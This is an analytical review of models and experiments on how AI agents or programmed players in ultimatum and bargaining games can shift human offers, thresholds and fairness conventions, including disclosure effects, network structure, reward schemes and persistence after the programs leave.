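The left side of the first condition is what a proposer gains by offering AI agents slightly more. The chance of acceptance rises at the rate *f*′, and each acceptance is worth 1 − *r*. The right side is the cost of paying the extra amount to AI agents that would have accepted anyway and to people, who outnumber the AI agents by (1 − γ)/γ to one. The cost of paying people more is missing from the third outcome because people are refusing each other's offers, so raising those offers costs nothing.

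Cimpeanu and Stewart simulated 100 people, with AI agents involved in a tenth of interactions and a target of 25. They ran the simulations 20 times from each of about 10,000 combinations of starting offer and threshold. All three outcomes occurred from a substantial part of these starting points. The second and third outcomes were possible at every slope, but the first required a steep slope.

### How strict a rare AI responder has to be

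The first condition determines how steeply an AI agent's chance of accepting must rise with the offer. Suppose everyone offers 25 points and one proposer considers offering 26. If one in ten partners is an AI agent, the proposer gives up 9 more points across the nine people, plus an average of half a point to the AI agent, which accepts half the time. The proposer keeps about 75 points from each accepted offer, so to offset this loss, the extra point must raise the AI agent's chance of accepting by 9.5/75, or almost 13 percentage points. If half the partners are AI agents, the required increase is 1.5/75, or 2 percentage points.

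The table gives the smallest slope at which the first condition has a solution, recalculated from the published equation with a target of 25.

| | AI in 10% of interactions | AI in 50% of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest slope θ | 50.5 | 7.1 |
| Split people settle on at that slope | about 25 | about 15 |
| Chance the AI accepts an offer of 20 | 7% | 41% |
| Chance the AI accepts an offer of 30 | 93% | 59% |

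With AI agents in half of interactions, a slope of 7.1 supports a split of only 15, and a split of 25 requires a slope of 8. To raise people's offers, a rare AI responder therefore has to reject almost every offer below some threshold and accept almost every offer above it. If it is only somewhat more likely to accept better offers, people do better to risk an occasional refusal than to raise their offers to everyone.

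A steep curve has its own drawback: it gives people no reason to leave an offer of zero. Someone who offers 1 point instead of nothing is still refused almost every time by an AI agent with a target of 25. Cimpeanu and Stewart show that the zero state is sure to break down only if

$$\gamma>\frac{1}{f'(0)-f(0)+1}$$

At a slope of 51, nearly all interactions must therefore be with AI agents. At a slope of 7, about 58% must be, and with a target of 25 no other slope requires a noticeably smaller share. So in this model, a minority of AI agents cannot move people who start at zero and change in small steps.

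Larger steps make this easier. At a slope of 51, someone who jumps from 0 to about 30 earns more once AI agents make up about 32% of interactions. The break-even points in Song and colleagues' model also assume that people jump from one offer to another. Cimpeanu and Stewart keep the AI agent's target fixed, but an agent could start with a target close to the existing convention and raise it gradually, since its influence is greatest where its curve is steepest.

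The preprint's payoffs also seem to allow more equilibria than the three it lists. Suppose everyone offers and demands 15. As in the ordinary game, nobody gains by offering less or demanding more, and here someone who demands less also gets less from the AI. Only a higher offer could raise a player's payoff, and a steep curve around 25 gives almost no reward for that at 15. A convention of 15 should therefore survive small changes. The reported simulations nevertheless sort populations into the three outcomes, and the preprint does not discuss the levels in between.

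### When people refuse one another

In the third outcome, with a slope of 51 and AI agents in a tenth of interactions, people offer about 32 and insist on at least 50, so they refuse every offer from each other. The AI agents accept about 97% of people's offers and, if they estimate thresholds correctly, offer people 50. A person who plays once in each role with every partner earns an average of about 12 points per partner, compared with 90 when everyone offers zero and accepts zero.

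People treat the AI agents fairly here, so the agents pass the first test of norm-setting. But the agents have also ended the old convention among people without replacing it with another split that people both offer and accept. Anyone who looked only at deals between people and AI agents would think the intervention had worked.

This outcome depends on the assumption that people change in small steps. Someone who lowered their threshold from 50 to 49 would still refuse every human offer and would get a point less from each AI agent. But someone who dropped straight to 32 could accept all the human offers, gaining about 29 points per partner on average and losing about 2 from the AI agents. People who never reached a deal with each other would probably try something like this fairly soon. Step size also affects the result in the models that Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt.

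Cimpeanu and Stewart report that the third outcome disappears if the target is 50. They write that only Cases I and II then remain, "with Case II corresponding to complete fairness", but their list defines Case I as success and Case II as failure. The methods section swaps the same two labels, so this looks like a numbering slip. The supplementary text clarifies that with a target of 50, the population ends up either completely fair or at zero.

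The payoffs suggest that this happens because AI agents with a target of 50 and any slope above 4 reward higher offers up to 50. Thresholds in the simulations cannot go above 50, so once offers reach that level, they satisfy every threshold and people start accepting each other's offers again.

### What happens when people know

Cimpeanu and Stewart first assume that people don't know which of their partners are artificial, then add a parameter β, the probability that a person knows. Someone who knows changes their usual offer and threshold by fixed percentages. The AI agent may also estimate thresholds more accurately if it discloses that it is an AI.

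They then ask which value of β earns the AI agent the most. Its earnings are linear in β, so the best policy is to disclose either every time or never. Suppose people offer 40 and demand at least 40, and the AI agent has a target of 25, a slope of 10, and a 90% chance of not underestimating a threshold, which rises to 91% if it discloses. Without disclosure, it earns about 33 points on average as responder and 54 as proposer. If disclosure leads people to offer it only 30, its responder earnings fall to about 19, because it gets less from each deal and refuses more often. For it to recover this loss as proposer, people would have to lower their thresholds to about 25.

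The published map of when honesty benefits an AI agent should be read with caution. It labels both higher offers to a known AI agent and higher thresholds for accepting its offers as "unambiguously positive" for the agent, but a higher threshold means that the agent has to offer more. The cause may be a formula in the methods section that reverses the sign of the threshold change.

These results are about the AI agent's earnings, but its influence on people can follow a quite different pattern. Suppose people always offer a known AI agent 25% less than they offer each other, so that offering it 25 means offering people 33. If the agent's slope is above about 67, the first condition then puts the human split at about 33, so the discount against machines raises what people offer each other. This result depends on the discount staying fixed. If people can learn separate offers for machines and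 people, disclosure removes the influence, as it would for strict AI responders in the two-population model.

Disclosure also tends to make the agent's task harder in the repeated donation game, a second game that Cimpeanu and Stewart study. Each player repeatedly decides whether to give up some of their payoff to provide the other with a larger benefit, and the person stays only if they receive a large enough share of the total. When the benefit is 1.5 times what the giver gives up and the person insists on 40%, only about 0.01% of randomly chosen AI strategies satisfy them. Disclosure usually makes such strategies even rarer, unless people accept a smaller share from a known machine or gain more from cooperating with it.

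### Offers to a group

Many offers go to a group, such as a committee, a union or several governments. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) studies an ultimatum game in which one proposer makes an offer to the rest of a group. If at least *M* of the responders accept, all the responders split the offer equally and the proposer keeps the rest. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

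A higher *M* makes low offers riskier. If each of nine responders has a 90% chance of accepting, at least one will almost certainly accept, but all nine will accept only 39% of the time.

The researchers tested this with 400 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 100 in each of four conditions. After passing a test on the rules, each participant stated one offer and one acceptance threshold. Participants received 40 cents plus a bonus of up to 60 cents that depended on how well their answers did in randomly formed, all-human groups.

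| Group size | Acceptances needed | Average offer | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 35.4% | 23.4% |

Offers were clearly higher under the stricter rule at both group sizes. Thresholds were also higher, but the difference was statistically significant only in groups of five. Group size had no consistent effect on offers.

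Santos and colleagues conclude that stricter rules make people fairer, but this is true only in a limited sense. In a group of ten, a proposer would have to offer 90% of the sum to split it equally. Under the strictest rule, the average offer gave each responder about 4% and left the proposer with about 65%. People seem to have adjusted to the risk of refusal, as proposers do in the two-player game. The experiment does not show that they changed their view of what split is right.

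### Why ten fixed agents were enough

Santos and colleagues then built an evolutionary model with 100 individuals in groups of ten. An offer is either 60 or 10, and the group accepts if at least five of its nine responders do. Pro-social individuals offer 60 and insist on 60, asocial ones offer and accept 10, and generous ones offer 60 but accept 10. The model leaves out the fourth type, which offers 10 and insists on 60. Without AI agents, almost everyone is asocial unless at least eight responders must accept.

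The researchers then made some of the 100 individuals permanently pro-social. With ten of these agents, more than 80% of the population, including the agents, was pro-social in the long run. According to the paper, this happens because people have more pro-social individuals to copy and because low offers fail more often.

At the start, pro-social behavior must spread almost entirely through copying. With ten pro-social agents in a population of 100, the chance that five or more of nine randomly chosen responders are pro-social is below 1 in 2,000. Low offers therefore almost never fail, and refusals make them unprofitable only once a little over half the population is pro-social.

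Copying can get the population that far because selection is weak. The selection intensity is 1, and in a group game where anyone might be picked as proposer, making low offers earns an asocial individual only about 5 points more, or 0.05 in the equations. A pro-social person who compares themselves with an asocial one therefore copies them only 51% of the time. Suppose 30 individuals are pro-social and ten of them are fixed agents. Asocial people can copy any of the 30, but only the 20 who aren't agents can become asocial, and this difference easily outweighs the 51% to 49% disadvantage. The researchers report similar results at intensities of 0.5 and 2. At 100, the highest intensity in Song and colleagues' model, a pro-social person would copy an asocial one more than 99% of the time, and ten agents would refuse far too few offers to make up for it.

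The three models therefore measure quite different kinds of leverage.

| | Song and colleagues | Cimpeanu and Stewart | Santos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's roles | Fixed | Both | Both |
| Possible offers | 2 | Any from 0 to 50 in simulations | 2 |
| AI as proposer | Fair to all, or only to the strict | Matches each person's threshold | Fair to all |
| AI as responder | Refuses every low offer | More likely to accept higher offers | Refuses every low offer |
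| People can copy the AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Errors in reading thresholds | None | Allowed | AI does not read thresholds |

In Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, the AI agent can underestimate a person's threshold, but the condition for a fair outcome does not depend on how often it does so. The probability that it does not underestimate a threshold is α, and a person with threshold *q* earns α*q* from the AI's offers. A lower α weakens the reward for demanding more but never reverses it. However, the analysis assumes that α is the same at every threshold and that overestimates are harmless. If the AI agent underestimated demanding people more often, people might no longer earn more by raising their thresholds, much as errors can cancel the Discriminatory AI's effect in the two-population model.

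### Networks and starting points

In all three models, anyone can meet anyone, whereas in most work on networks, people bargain with their neighbours and copy them. The following results do not specifically involve software, but a person who always plays fair has the same effect in the equations as an AI agent with the same fixed rule.

*Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulates 1,000 players around a ring, each with 40 neighbours. Every player occasionally offers and demands 50, an equal split, for a round, whatever their usual strategy. Without these fair rounds, the average offer was about 15. When players acted fairly more than about 5% of the time, every simulation ended at an equal split. Between 1% and 5%, the result depended on whether a cluster of fair players formed early and grew.

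The change is sudden because a split spreads by itself only once enough of the population has adopted it. Suppose some people offer and demand a share *C*, while others offer and accept next to nothing. The first type earns more on average once it makes up more than a fraction *C* of the population, so an equal split needs half the population behind it and a split of 25 needs a quarter. In a simplified version of the model, a steady supply of fair acts removes this barrier if its rate exceeds 5.3% for an equal split, or 1.4% for a split of 25.

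The share of AI agents needed to make a population fair depends heavily on where the population starts. The 5% figure comes from populations whose initial offers and thresholds are spread at random between 0 and 100, so many people begin with quite high ones. When Zheng and colleagues started a fully mixed population from an unfair convention, more than 10% were needed. Once the population was fair, about 1% was enough to keep it fair. An AI agent entering an established market faces the harder case, since people there already have a convention.

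In *Pinning control of social fairness in the Ultimatum game* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), some players are permanently fair instead. On the ring, ten fair players out of 1,000 changed almost nothing, 30 made everyone fair in half the runs, and 50 did so every time. On a random network with an average of four links per player, it took about 80 to make everyone fair every time. On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many links, making only the largest hub fair was enough, even with 10,000 players. These populations also began with random strategies.

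The hub result depends on adding up each player's earnings from games with all its neighbours. A hub plays many more games than the people around it, so it usually earns more in total even if it earns less per game, and people copy high earners. If people compared earnings per game, a hub would probably have less influence. An employee or a small supplier, for example, may not learn much about how to bargain from a large employer's total profits.

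In the same work, offers began to fall once the largest hub was no longer kept permanently fair, but slowly enough that control could be intermittent. Keeping the hub fair for about 2% of each 4,610-step cycle maintained an equal split. As in Song and colleagues' model, the fair convention needs continued intervention, though here very little. Fair players also earned less than others while the population was unfair, so someone would have to cover that loss.

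### Paying people to be fair

An institution could also reward fair people directly instead of adding AI agents. In *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021) compared the cost of rewarding different kinds of fairness on a grid of 10,000 players who each bargained with four neighbours. Rewarding only people who were fair in both roles was usually cheapest. Rewarding everyone who made fair offers was less reliable, because some of them also accepted low offers, which let unfair neighbours profit. When the institution could observe each neighbourhood, it did best by paying a fair person only if at most one of their four neighbours was fair.

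*Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on scale-free networks, again found that rewarding people who were fair in both roles cost least on average. Rewarding fair responders came next, and rewarding fair proposers was much more expensive, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that AI responders have more influence than unconditionally generous AI proposers. On networks with more tightly knit neighbourhoods, however, rewarding fair proposers was sometimes the cheapest option. Both studies count a population as fair if its offers are high, even if people would accept less.

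Hubs are less powerful here than in Zheng and colleagues' model. Making at least 75% of offers fair cost about 67,000 units when the best-connected people were rewarded, against 113,000 for the best scheme based on neighbourhoods. For 99%, rewarding the best-connected people cost about 513,000, while the neighbourhood scheme still cost 113,000. The hubs had too little influence on the poorly connected parts of the network. The models differ in how people copy others and in whether the hub is rewarded for fairness or made fair, so it is hard to say which better shows what one dominant AI negotiator could do.

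### Newer models of networks and learning

Song and colleagues list networks, AI agents that learn, and mistakes in recognising people's strategies as open questions for their two-population model. A newer paper, *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), covers networks, but models deception instead of bargaining. The researchers simulated 900 players who could deceive, tell the truth, or tell the truth and give up some payoff to check what others told them. They then made some players permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators.

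Permanent truth-tellers increased deception because they were easy victims. On a square grid, deceivers made up about 85% of the remaining players when 13% of players were permanent truth-tellers. Permanent investigators reduced deception, and truth-telling peaked at about 66% when they made up 29% of players. Adding more of either type beyond these levels had less effect. On scale-free networks, the effects were strongest when only 1% or 2% of players had a fixed strategy.

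The contrast resembles the one between AI agents that give everyone a fair offer and AI agents that refuse unfair ones. But the backfiring may not occur in the two-population ultimatum game. A deceiver profits directly from each truth-teller, whereas a human proposer never meets a generous AI proposer and gains nothing from it. The result that influence peaks at a moderate number of agents may not apply either, because it comes from a game in which the three strategies keep displacing each other in a cycle, and the simple ultimatum game has no such cycle.

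Another group of models changes how players learn by using Q-learning. Each player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, without looking at what others earn. *Decoding fairness* (2024) applies Q-learning to one proposer and one responder, then to a larger population on a lattice. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), such players can become fair without reputation or any other outside help, whether their roles are fixed, random or alternating. On a two-dimensional grid, they reached fairer splits than players who copied each other, especially if they gave weight to past experience and future rewards.

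*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives learners two goals, their own earnings and fairness. Putting more weight on fairness does not always shift responders' behavior in the same direction. An AI agent that made people care more about fairness could therefore have uneven effects on which offers they accept.

These learning models include only people, not AI agents that follow fixed rules. If people learn mainly from their own results, an AI agent could not influence them by getting them to imitate it, which is how a single AI responder or ten pro-social agents had such large effects under weak selection. It could still influence them through the offers it makes and refuses. But people would also start out fairer than the imitators in Song and colleagues' model, so the AI agent would have less to change.

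## Experiments that placed programmed players among people

Economists put programs with fixed rules into human bargaining groups long before researchers modelled AI agents this way. *An Experiment with Ultimatum Bargaining in a Changing Environment* (Winter and Zamir, 1997) found that such programs could move human offers by roughly 10 points out of 100, up or down. In two other experiments, the programs left partway through, and people often kept to the split they had learned, at least for the rest of the session. But all these experiments used programs on both sides of the bargain at once, so the results are weak evidence on whether AI proposers or AI responders have more leverage.

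### How the programs changed offers

A lottery assigned each participant the role of proposer or responder for the whole session, which lasted 50 or 70 rounds. In every round, participants played one ultimatum game over 100 points with a randomly chosen partner. They did not know that some of these partners were programs.

Each programmed proposer picked its offers at random from a narrow range. Each programmed responder picked its acceptance threshold from the same range and accepted anything above it. Winter and Zamir called the programs "tough" if the range was 13–16 or 23–26, and "fair" if it was 46–49. The word "tough" suits only the proposers, because a "tough" responder accepted low offers and was therefore easy to bargain with.

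The table shows what human proposers offered, using figures from Zamir's lecture. Half the programs in each session were proposers and half were responders.

| People | Programs | Programs' range | Average offer, first 10 rounds | Average offer, last 10 rounds | Most common offer, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | | 38.8 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 20 | none | | 43.1 | 42.1 | 40 |
| 12 | 8 | 23–26 | 47.4 | 32.2 | 30 |
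| 20 | 14 | 23–26 | 38.1 | 32.7 | 30 |
| 12 | added gradually | 13–16 | 45.5 | 35.1 | 30 |
| 20 | added gradually | 13–16 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 20 |
| 12 | 8 | 46–49 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 50 |
| 18 | 12 | 46–49 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 50 |

The lecture's table gives the range in the seventh session as 23–26, which looks like a misprint. In the text, Zamir counts only sessions three to six as tough, and the lecture's graphs include a 12-person session with a range of 46–49.

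Offers moved towards the programs' range in all six sessions with programs and hardly moved in the two without them. In the two sessions with a range of 23–26, offers began nine points apart and ended less than one point apart. In the 18-person session with fair programs, the share of offers around 50 rose from 58% in the first ten rounds to 89% in the last ten. The toughest programs had a less uniform effect. In the larger session that used them, only 37% of the final offers were around 20, and the rest were spread widely above that.

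There were only two sessions of each kind, and the people within a session influenced each other, so each session counts as one observation. Still, the final averages with fair programs, tough programs and no programs do not overlap.

### A heavy dose of programs

People played programs more often than would be expected from the programs' share of the players, because Winter and Zamir matched every program with a person in every round. In a session with six human proposers and four programmed responders, programs made up 40% of the responders, but each human proposer played a program in two-thirds of the rounds.

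That is far more than the incentives required. By the calculation at the start of this reference, proposers earn more from offering 50 than 40 once just over one-sixth of their partners refuse anything less than 50, and the fair programs made up four times that share. An offer of 40 could earn a proposer at most 20 points on average, because two-thirds of such offers failed, while an offer of 50 earned 50 as long as people accepted it. The experiment therefore confirms that proposers follow a strong incentive, but it does not show how few programs would have been enough.

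The incentive in the tough sessions was weaker. Tough programs made low offers safer, but a proposer's gain from a low offer still depended on the human responders. Suppose people always accept 40. Without programs, an offer of 30 earns more than an offer of 40 only if people accept it more than 86% of the time. If two-thirds of a proposer's partners are programs that accept 30, that threshold falls to 57%.

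### Why the two roles cannot be separated

Zamir explains the lower offers mainly by a direct effect. Programmed responders accepted low offers, so human proposers learned that offering 50 was wasteful. Zamir also describes a weaker, indirect effect. Programmed proposers kept making low offers, which may have made the people who received them more willing to accept. Human proposers would then have learned from those people's responses, too, that they could offer less.

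This is plausible, but the design cannot show how much each effect contributed, because every session with programs had equal numbers of them in both roles, with the same range. If people would have accepted offers of 30 more than 57% of the time anyway, the programmed responders could have lowered offers on their own. If people had instead refused most offers of that size, as the Americans did in Zamir's four-country experiment, offers of 40 would probably have remained more profitable until the programmed proposers had made people more tolerant.

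The balance between the two roles may also have differed between tough and fair sessions. A responder who refuses 25 points from a tough program loses those points each time, which is a reason to accept lower offers. A fair program that offers 48 gives people almost no reason to raise the minimum they accept, much like the Samaritan proposers in Song and colleagues' model. Programmed proposers could therefore have helped to lower offers in the tough sessions while doing little to raise them in the fair ones.

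To measure each side's leverage, experimenters would have to run some sessions where programs play only as responders and others where they play only as proposers, with people meeting programs the same number of times in both. No published ultimatum experiment appears to have done this.

The journal version, *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment* (Winter and Zamir, 2005), describes the results as support for an evolutionary explanation of how people play. The results show that behaviour depends on who else is in the population. But proposers could have learned what to offer from their own accepted and refused offers, without copying anyone who earned more. The experiment therefore supports the payoff channel in the evolutionary models but does not test the copying channel, which accounts for most of the effect under weak selection.

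### Telling people that programs were present

In six further sessions, Winter and Zamir told participants that they might sometimes play a computer program instead of a person, but not how likely this was or how the programs behaved. Zamir reports no significant differences between these sessions and the others.

This is a fairly mild form of disclosure. Participants knew that some group members were programs but could not tell whether their current partner was one, so a proposer who wanted to offer machines less than people could not do so. The result suggests that just suspecting some partners are artificial does not stop people from adapting to them, although a real difference could easily go undetected in six sessions. It does not show what happens when every AI partner is labeled, in which case the machine penalty could lead people to keep one standard for people and another for machines.

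People clearly changed how they treated the programs, which is the first test of norm-setting, and human responders received different offers as a by-product. But the programs stayed until the end of every session, so the experiment cannot show whether proposers had also changed their view of what they owed other people.

### How refusals teach proposers

Programmed responders could have such a strong direct effect because proposers change their offers after a refusal. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) measured this with only human players in *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*. Proposers could split 10 points equally or keep 8 and give the responder 2. Responders could refuse only the unequal split. In half of the 12 sessions, proposers learned immediately whether the responder had accepted. In the other half, they saw only a question mark and learned their total earnings at the end.

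Each session had eight proposers and eight responders, who played eight rounds and never met the same partner twice. A responder who refused an offer therefore could not benefit if that proposer later changed their behaviour, though other responders could.

Responders refused 40.6% of unequal offers when proposers could see the refusal (the open sessions), and 22.5% when they could not. Abbink and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a basic resistance to unfairness and the difference to an attempt to educate proposers. The difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.051), and refusal rates in the open sessions ranged from 10% to 80%. Responders may also have refused more often in the open sessions because they liked the proposer knowing that they had refused. But refusals in the open sessions became less common in the second half, and in the last two rounds the refusal rates in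 the two conditions were almost the same. That fits an attempt to teach, since responders have little to gain from teaching proposers when few rounds remain.

Refusals made proposers more likely to offer an equal split, but the effect didn't last long. Proposers switched to an equal split after 44% of the refusals they saw, compared with 11% of acceptances, and 46% of equal offers were followed by an unequal one in the next round. The open sessions in which responders refused most in the first half had the largest later increases in equal offers. Responders seemed to do worst where refusals were neither rare nor very common, because refusing lost them money without changing offers enough to make up for it. Abbink and colleagues treat this last pattern as tentative because there were only 12 sessions.

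The journal version, *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2004), describes refusals as a public good. The responder who refuses bears the cost, and all responders benefit from a reputation for toughness. People tend to provide too little of such goods. A program could make a difference because it can refuse as reliably in the last round as in the first, provided its owner is willing to bear the cost.

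The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many such programs might be needed when people already refuse some low offers. An unequal offer earns the proposer 8 points if the responder accepts, while an equal split earns a certain 5, so the unequal offer earns less on average once responders refuse it more than 37.5% of the time. In the second half of the open sessions, people refused about 29% of unequal offers. If that rate held, programs that refused every unequal offer would need to make up only about 12% of responders to make the equal split more profitable. If people accepted everything, as they do in the unfair state of Song and colleagues' model, the programs would need to make up 37.5%. Leaving human refusals out of a model therefore roughly triples the estimate of how many programs are needed.

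However, proposers made equal offers about half the time when they could not see the responses, but only 36% of the time when they could. This gap appeared in the first round. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who expect feedback test whether a low offer will be accepted, while those who expect none avoid the risk. If so, people who know they will get an immediate answer from an automated responder may begin with low offers to test it, and its influence will depend on how it responds to them.

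### When the programs leave

The most direct evidence on persistence comes from an older experiment with a different bargaining game. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Both players first stated how many tickets they wanted. If the demands added up to more than 100, each player either repeated their demand or accepted the tickets that the other's demand left over. If both repeated their demands, neither got anything.

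Two divisions seemed natural to people in earlier experiments of this kind. One is a 50–50 split, which gives both players the same chance of winning. The other gives 20 tickets to the player who could win $40 and 80 to the player who could win $10, so each wins $8 on average.

Participants played 25 games and believed that all their opponents were people. Two of the three groups played a program for the first 15 games and people for the last ten, while the third group played only people. In the first group, the programs steered participants towards the 20–80 division. The $40 players faced a program that demanded 75 to 80 tickets and never gave way, while the $10 players faced one that settled for as few as 20. In the second group, the programs steered participants towards 50–50 in a similar way.

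| Group | $40 player's average share when they agreed | Games without agreement, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs steered towards 20–80 | 27.3% | 9 |
| No programs | 43.2% | 15 |
| Programs steered towards 50–50 | 49.7% | 9 |

The differences lasted through all ten games, with no significant trend. A few people did not follow what they had learned. In the 20–80 group, 5 of the 41 agreements were equal splits.

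Roth and Schoumaker explain this by what players expect of each other. Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets and the $10 player demands 80. The $40 player can accept 20 for certain, or repeat the demand and get 50 if the other player gives way. Repeating is worthwhile only if the chance that the other player also repeats is below 60%. For the $10 player, who can accept 50 or hold out for 80, the limit is 37.5%. After 15 games, a $40 player who faced a program that never gave way has good reason to concede, and a $10 player whose opponents always conceded has good reason to hold out. When the two meet, each does what the other expects, so neither learns anything that would change their behaviour.

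This is good evidence that programs can establish a convention that people then maintain among themselves, but the experiment's design gave people some help in maintaining it. From game 16 on, each player saw how the opponent had behaved in the last five games against the program. A $10 player could see that the $40 player had been giving way, and the $40 player knew that the $10 player could see this. Without these records, the expectations might have faded sooner. Each condition also had only one group of ten people, so some of the difference may be due to who was in each group.

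The participants thought the programs were people, so they had no reason to discount what they had learned. Someone who has spent a month negotiating with a labelled AI agent might decide that they have learned nothing about how people will behave. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993), participants did know that they were playing machines.

### Which conventions lasted after disclosed robots

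Binmore and colleagues had groups of 12 people play ten practice games against opponents they were told were robots, then 40 games against each other. In each game, two players claimed lottery tickets at the same time, and both received their claims if the two were compatible. Player I could get up to 10 tickets and player II up to 5, and giving one player more usually meant taking a different number from the other. People took both roles in turn.

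The robots gradually moved their claims towards one of four solutions from bargaining theory. The equal-gains solution gives both players the same number of tickets. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them shares in proportion to the most each could get, the Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, and the utilitarian solution maximises the total. In the table, player I's tickets come first, and each figure is the average of the groups' median claims in that condition.

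| Solution the robots taught | Robots' target | Claims in the first games among people | Claims in the last games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1, 4.1 | 4.8, 3.8 | 6.7, 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 | 6.5, 3.3 | 7.6, 3.2 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 | 8.0, 3.0 | 8.3, 3.0 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9, 2.1 | 9.0, 2.3 | 8.5, 2.8 |

In all four groups, claims started fairly close to the solution people had learned by playing against the robots. Claims then stayed close to the Nash solution and moved only a little from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. People moved away from the equal-gains solution and the utilitarian solution, which they began to leave almost at once.

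The incentives explain the pattern. Claims near the limit of what was available succeeded only with some probability, so for most divisions one of the players could gain a little by claiming slightly more or less. Neither player could gain this way at only 12 pairs of claims, ranging from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5. Of the four solutions, only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lie within this range. By the end, the typical player in a group could gain only about a third of a cent per game by changing their claim.

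Even the conventions that did not last affected later claims. In ten games with robots, five of the main groups had learned equal gains and five had learned the utilitarian solution. After 40 games among people, player I's median claim was between 6.4 and 7.2 tickets in the equal-gains groups and between 7.9 and 9.3 in the utilitarian groups.

These results meet the second and third tests of norm-setting in a limited way. People used the robots' convention with each other even though they knew that the robots were not human and had left. Whether the convention then lasted depended on whether anyone could profit by abandoning it. Almost any split can be stable in the ordinary ultimatum game, so an AI agent could in principle leave behind many different conventions there, as long as responders' thresholds did not drift afterwards.

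The experiment also made it unusually easy for people to carry the convention over. The robot games were presented as practice for the games that followed, and a screen showed the latest claims of everyone a player might meet. In most groups, the screen also showed how many tickets a claim would earn on average if the others did not change theirs. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that the display may have drawn attention to choosing the claim that would earn the most. To check, they ran five more equal-gains groups without the earnings information. These groups drifted in the same direction and slightly further, ending at 7.3 and 3.3 tickets.

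### What the groups came to call fair

After the last game, Binmore and colleagues asked all 252 participants what amount would be fair for each player. Groups' answers mostly matched where their own play had ended. A line fitted to each group's median fair claim for player I against its median final claim had a slope of almost exactly 1, and final claims accounted for about 73% of the variation in fair claims between groups.

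Only this one of these experiments bears on whether people came to think of the new split as appropriate or merely got used to it. The robots had pushed the groups towards different splits at the start, so the groups are unlikely to have ended in different places because they arrived with different ideas of fairness. Their views on fairness seem to have followed their experience.

The link was much weaker for individuals. A person's final claim explained only about 14% of the variation in what they called fair, with a slope of 0.64. People in the same group could therefore disagree a good deal, even though the group's middle opinion was close to its practice. Participants may also have been reporting a familiar number, because they answered straight after 50 games by moving the same cursors they had used to make their claims. When Binmore and colleagues asked whether people ought to "play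 fair" or could use whatever bargaining power they had, only 35% chose fairness, so most participants apparently did not feel bound by what they called fair.

### From fixed rules to conversation

The programs in these experiments only stated numbers and accepted or refused offers. They could still change how people bargained because people met them many times within about an hour and saw clear results. People who met an AI agent only once a year, when changing jobs or renewing a contract, would have far fewer chances to learn from its refusals.

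A conversational agent could partly make up for this by explaining itself. Proposers in Abbink and colleagues' experiment had to infer from refusals alone what responders would accept, and they often went back to low offers. An agent that says it will never take less than half could spare people this trial and error, if they believe it. It could also tell them that an equal split is fair, which no program in these experiments did. It might therefore affect people's opinions without first changing their behaviour.

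Conversation could also weaken the effect. The fair programs never lowered their thresholds, so low offers could not succeed. People can argue with a conversational agent, and if it sometimes gives way, they may learn to press it. People who know which partner is the machine can also apply what they learn only to machines. Binmore and colleagues' participants carried the lesson over to people, but they had been told that playing the robots was practice for playing people.

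## Two-player experiments with disclosed AI partners

Newer bargaining experiments label the partner as an AI in each game, so participants can easily apply different standards to AIs and people. These experiments test the models' assumptions that an AI responder's refusals can raise human offers and that people hold an AI proposer to the same threshold as a human one. In the two experiments with the most detailed figures, people offered an AI responder about 3 points out of 100 less than they offered a person. Their responses to an AI's offers vary more, and seem to depend on how low the offer is and who gets the AI's money.

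### Offers to an AI responder

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,905 people recruited online. Participants played five games, including an ultimatum game over 10 units of experimental money. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the money. When the researchers disclosed ChatGPT's role, the other player made every decision twice, once for a partner who decided personally and once for a partner whose decision ChatGPT made. In some conditions chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others its user chose.

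On a scale of 100, participants offered 48.1 points on average when a person would respond to the offer and 45.3 when ChatGPT would. They also trusted and cooperated with ChatGPT less in the other games. Past use of ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the overall effect, and neither did letting users personalise the AI by answering seven questions about their own preferences.

Lower offers could mean that people care less about being fair to a machine, or that they expect it to accept less. Participants reported caring less about equality when the AI decided, which supports the first explanation. But ChatGPT did accept lower offers than people did, so anyone who expected this was right. A dictator game, where the other side cannot refuse, would have helped to separate the two explanations. Asking the same person for both offers may also have prompted some participants to make them different.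 The stakes were low, as participants earned about £2 in total for roughly 17 minutes of decisions.

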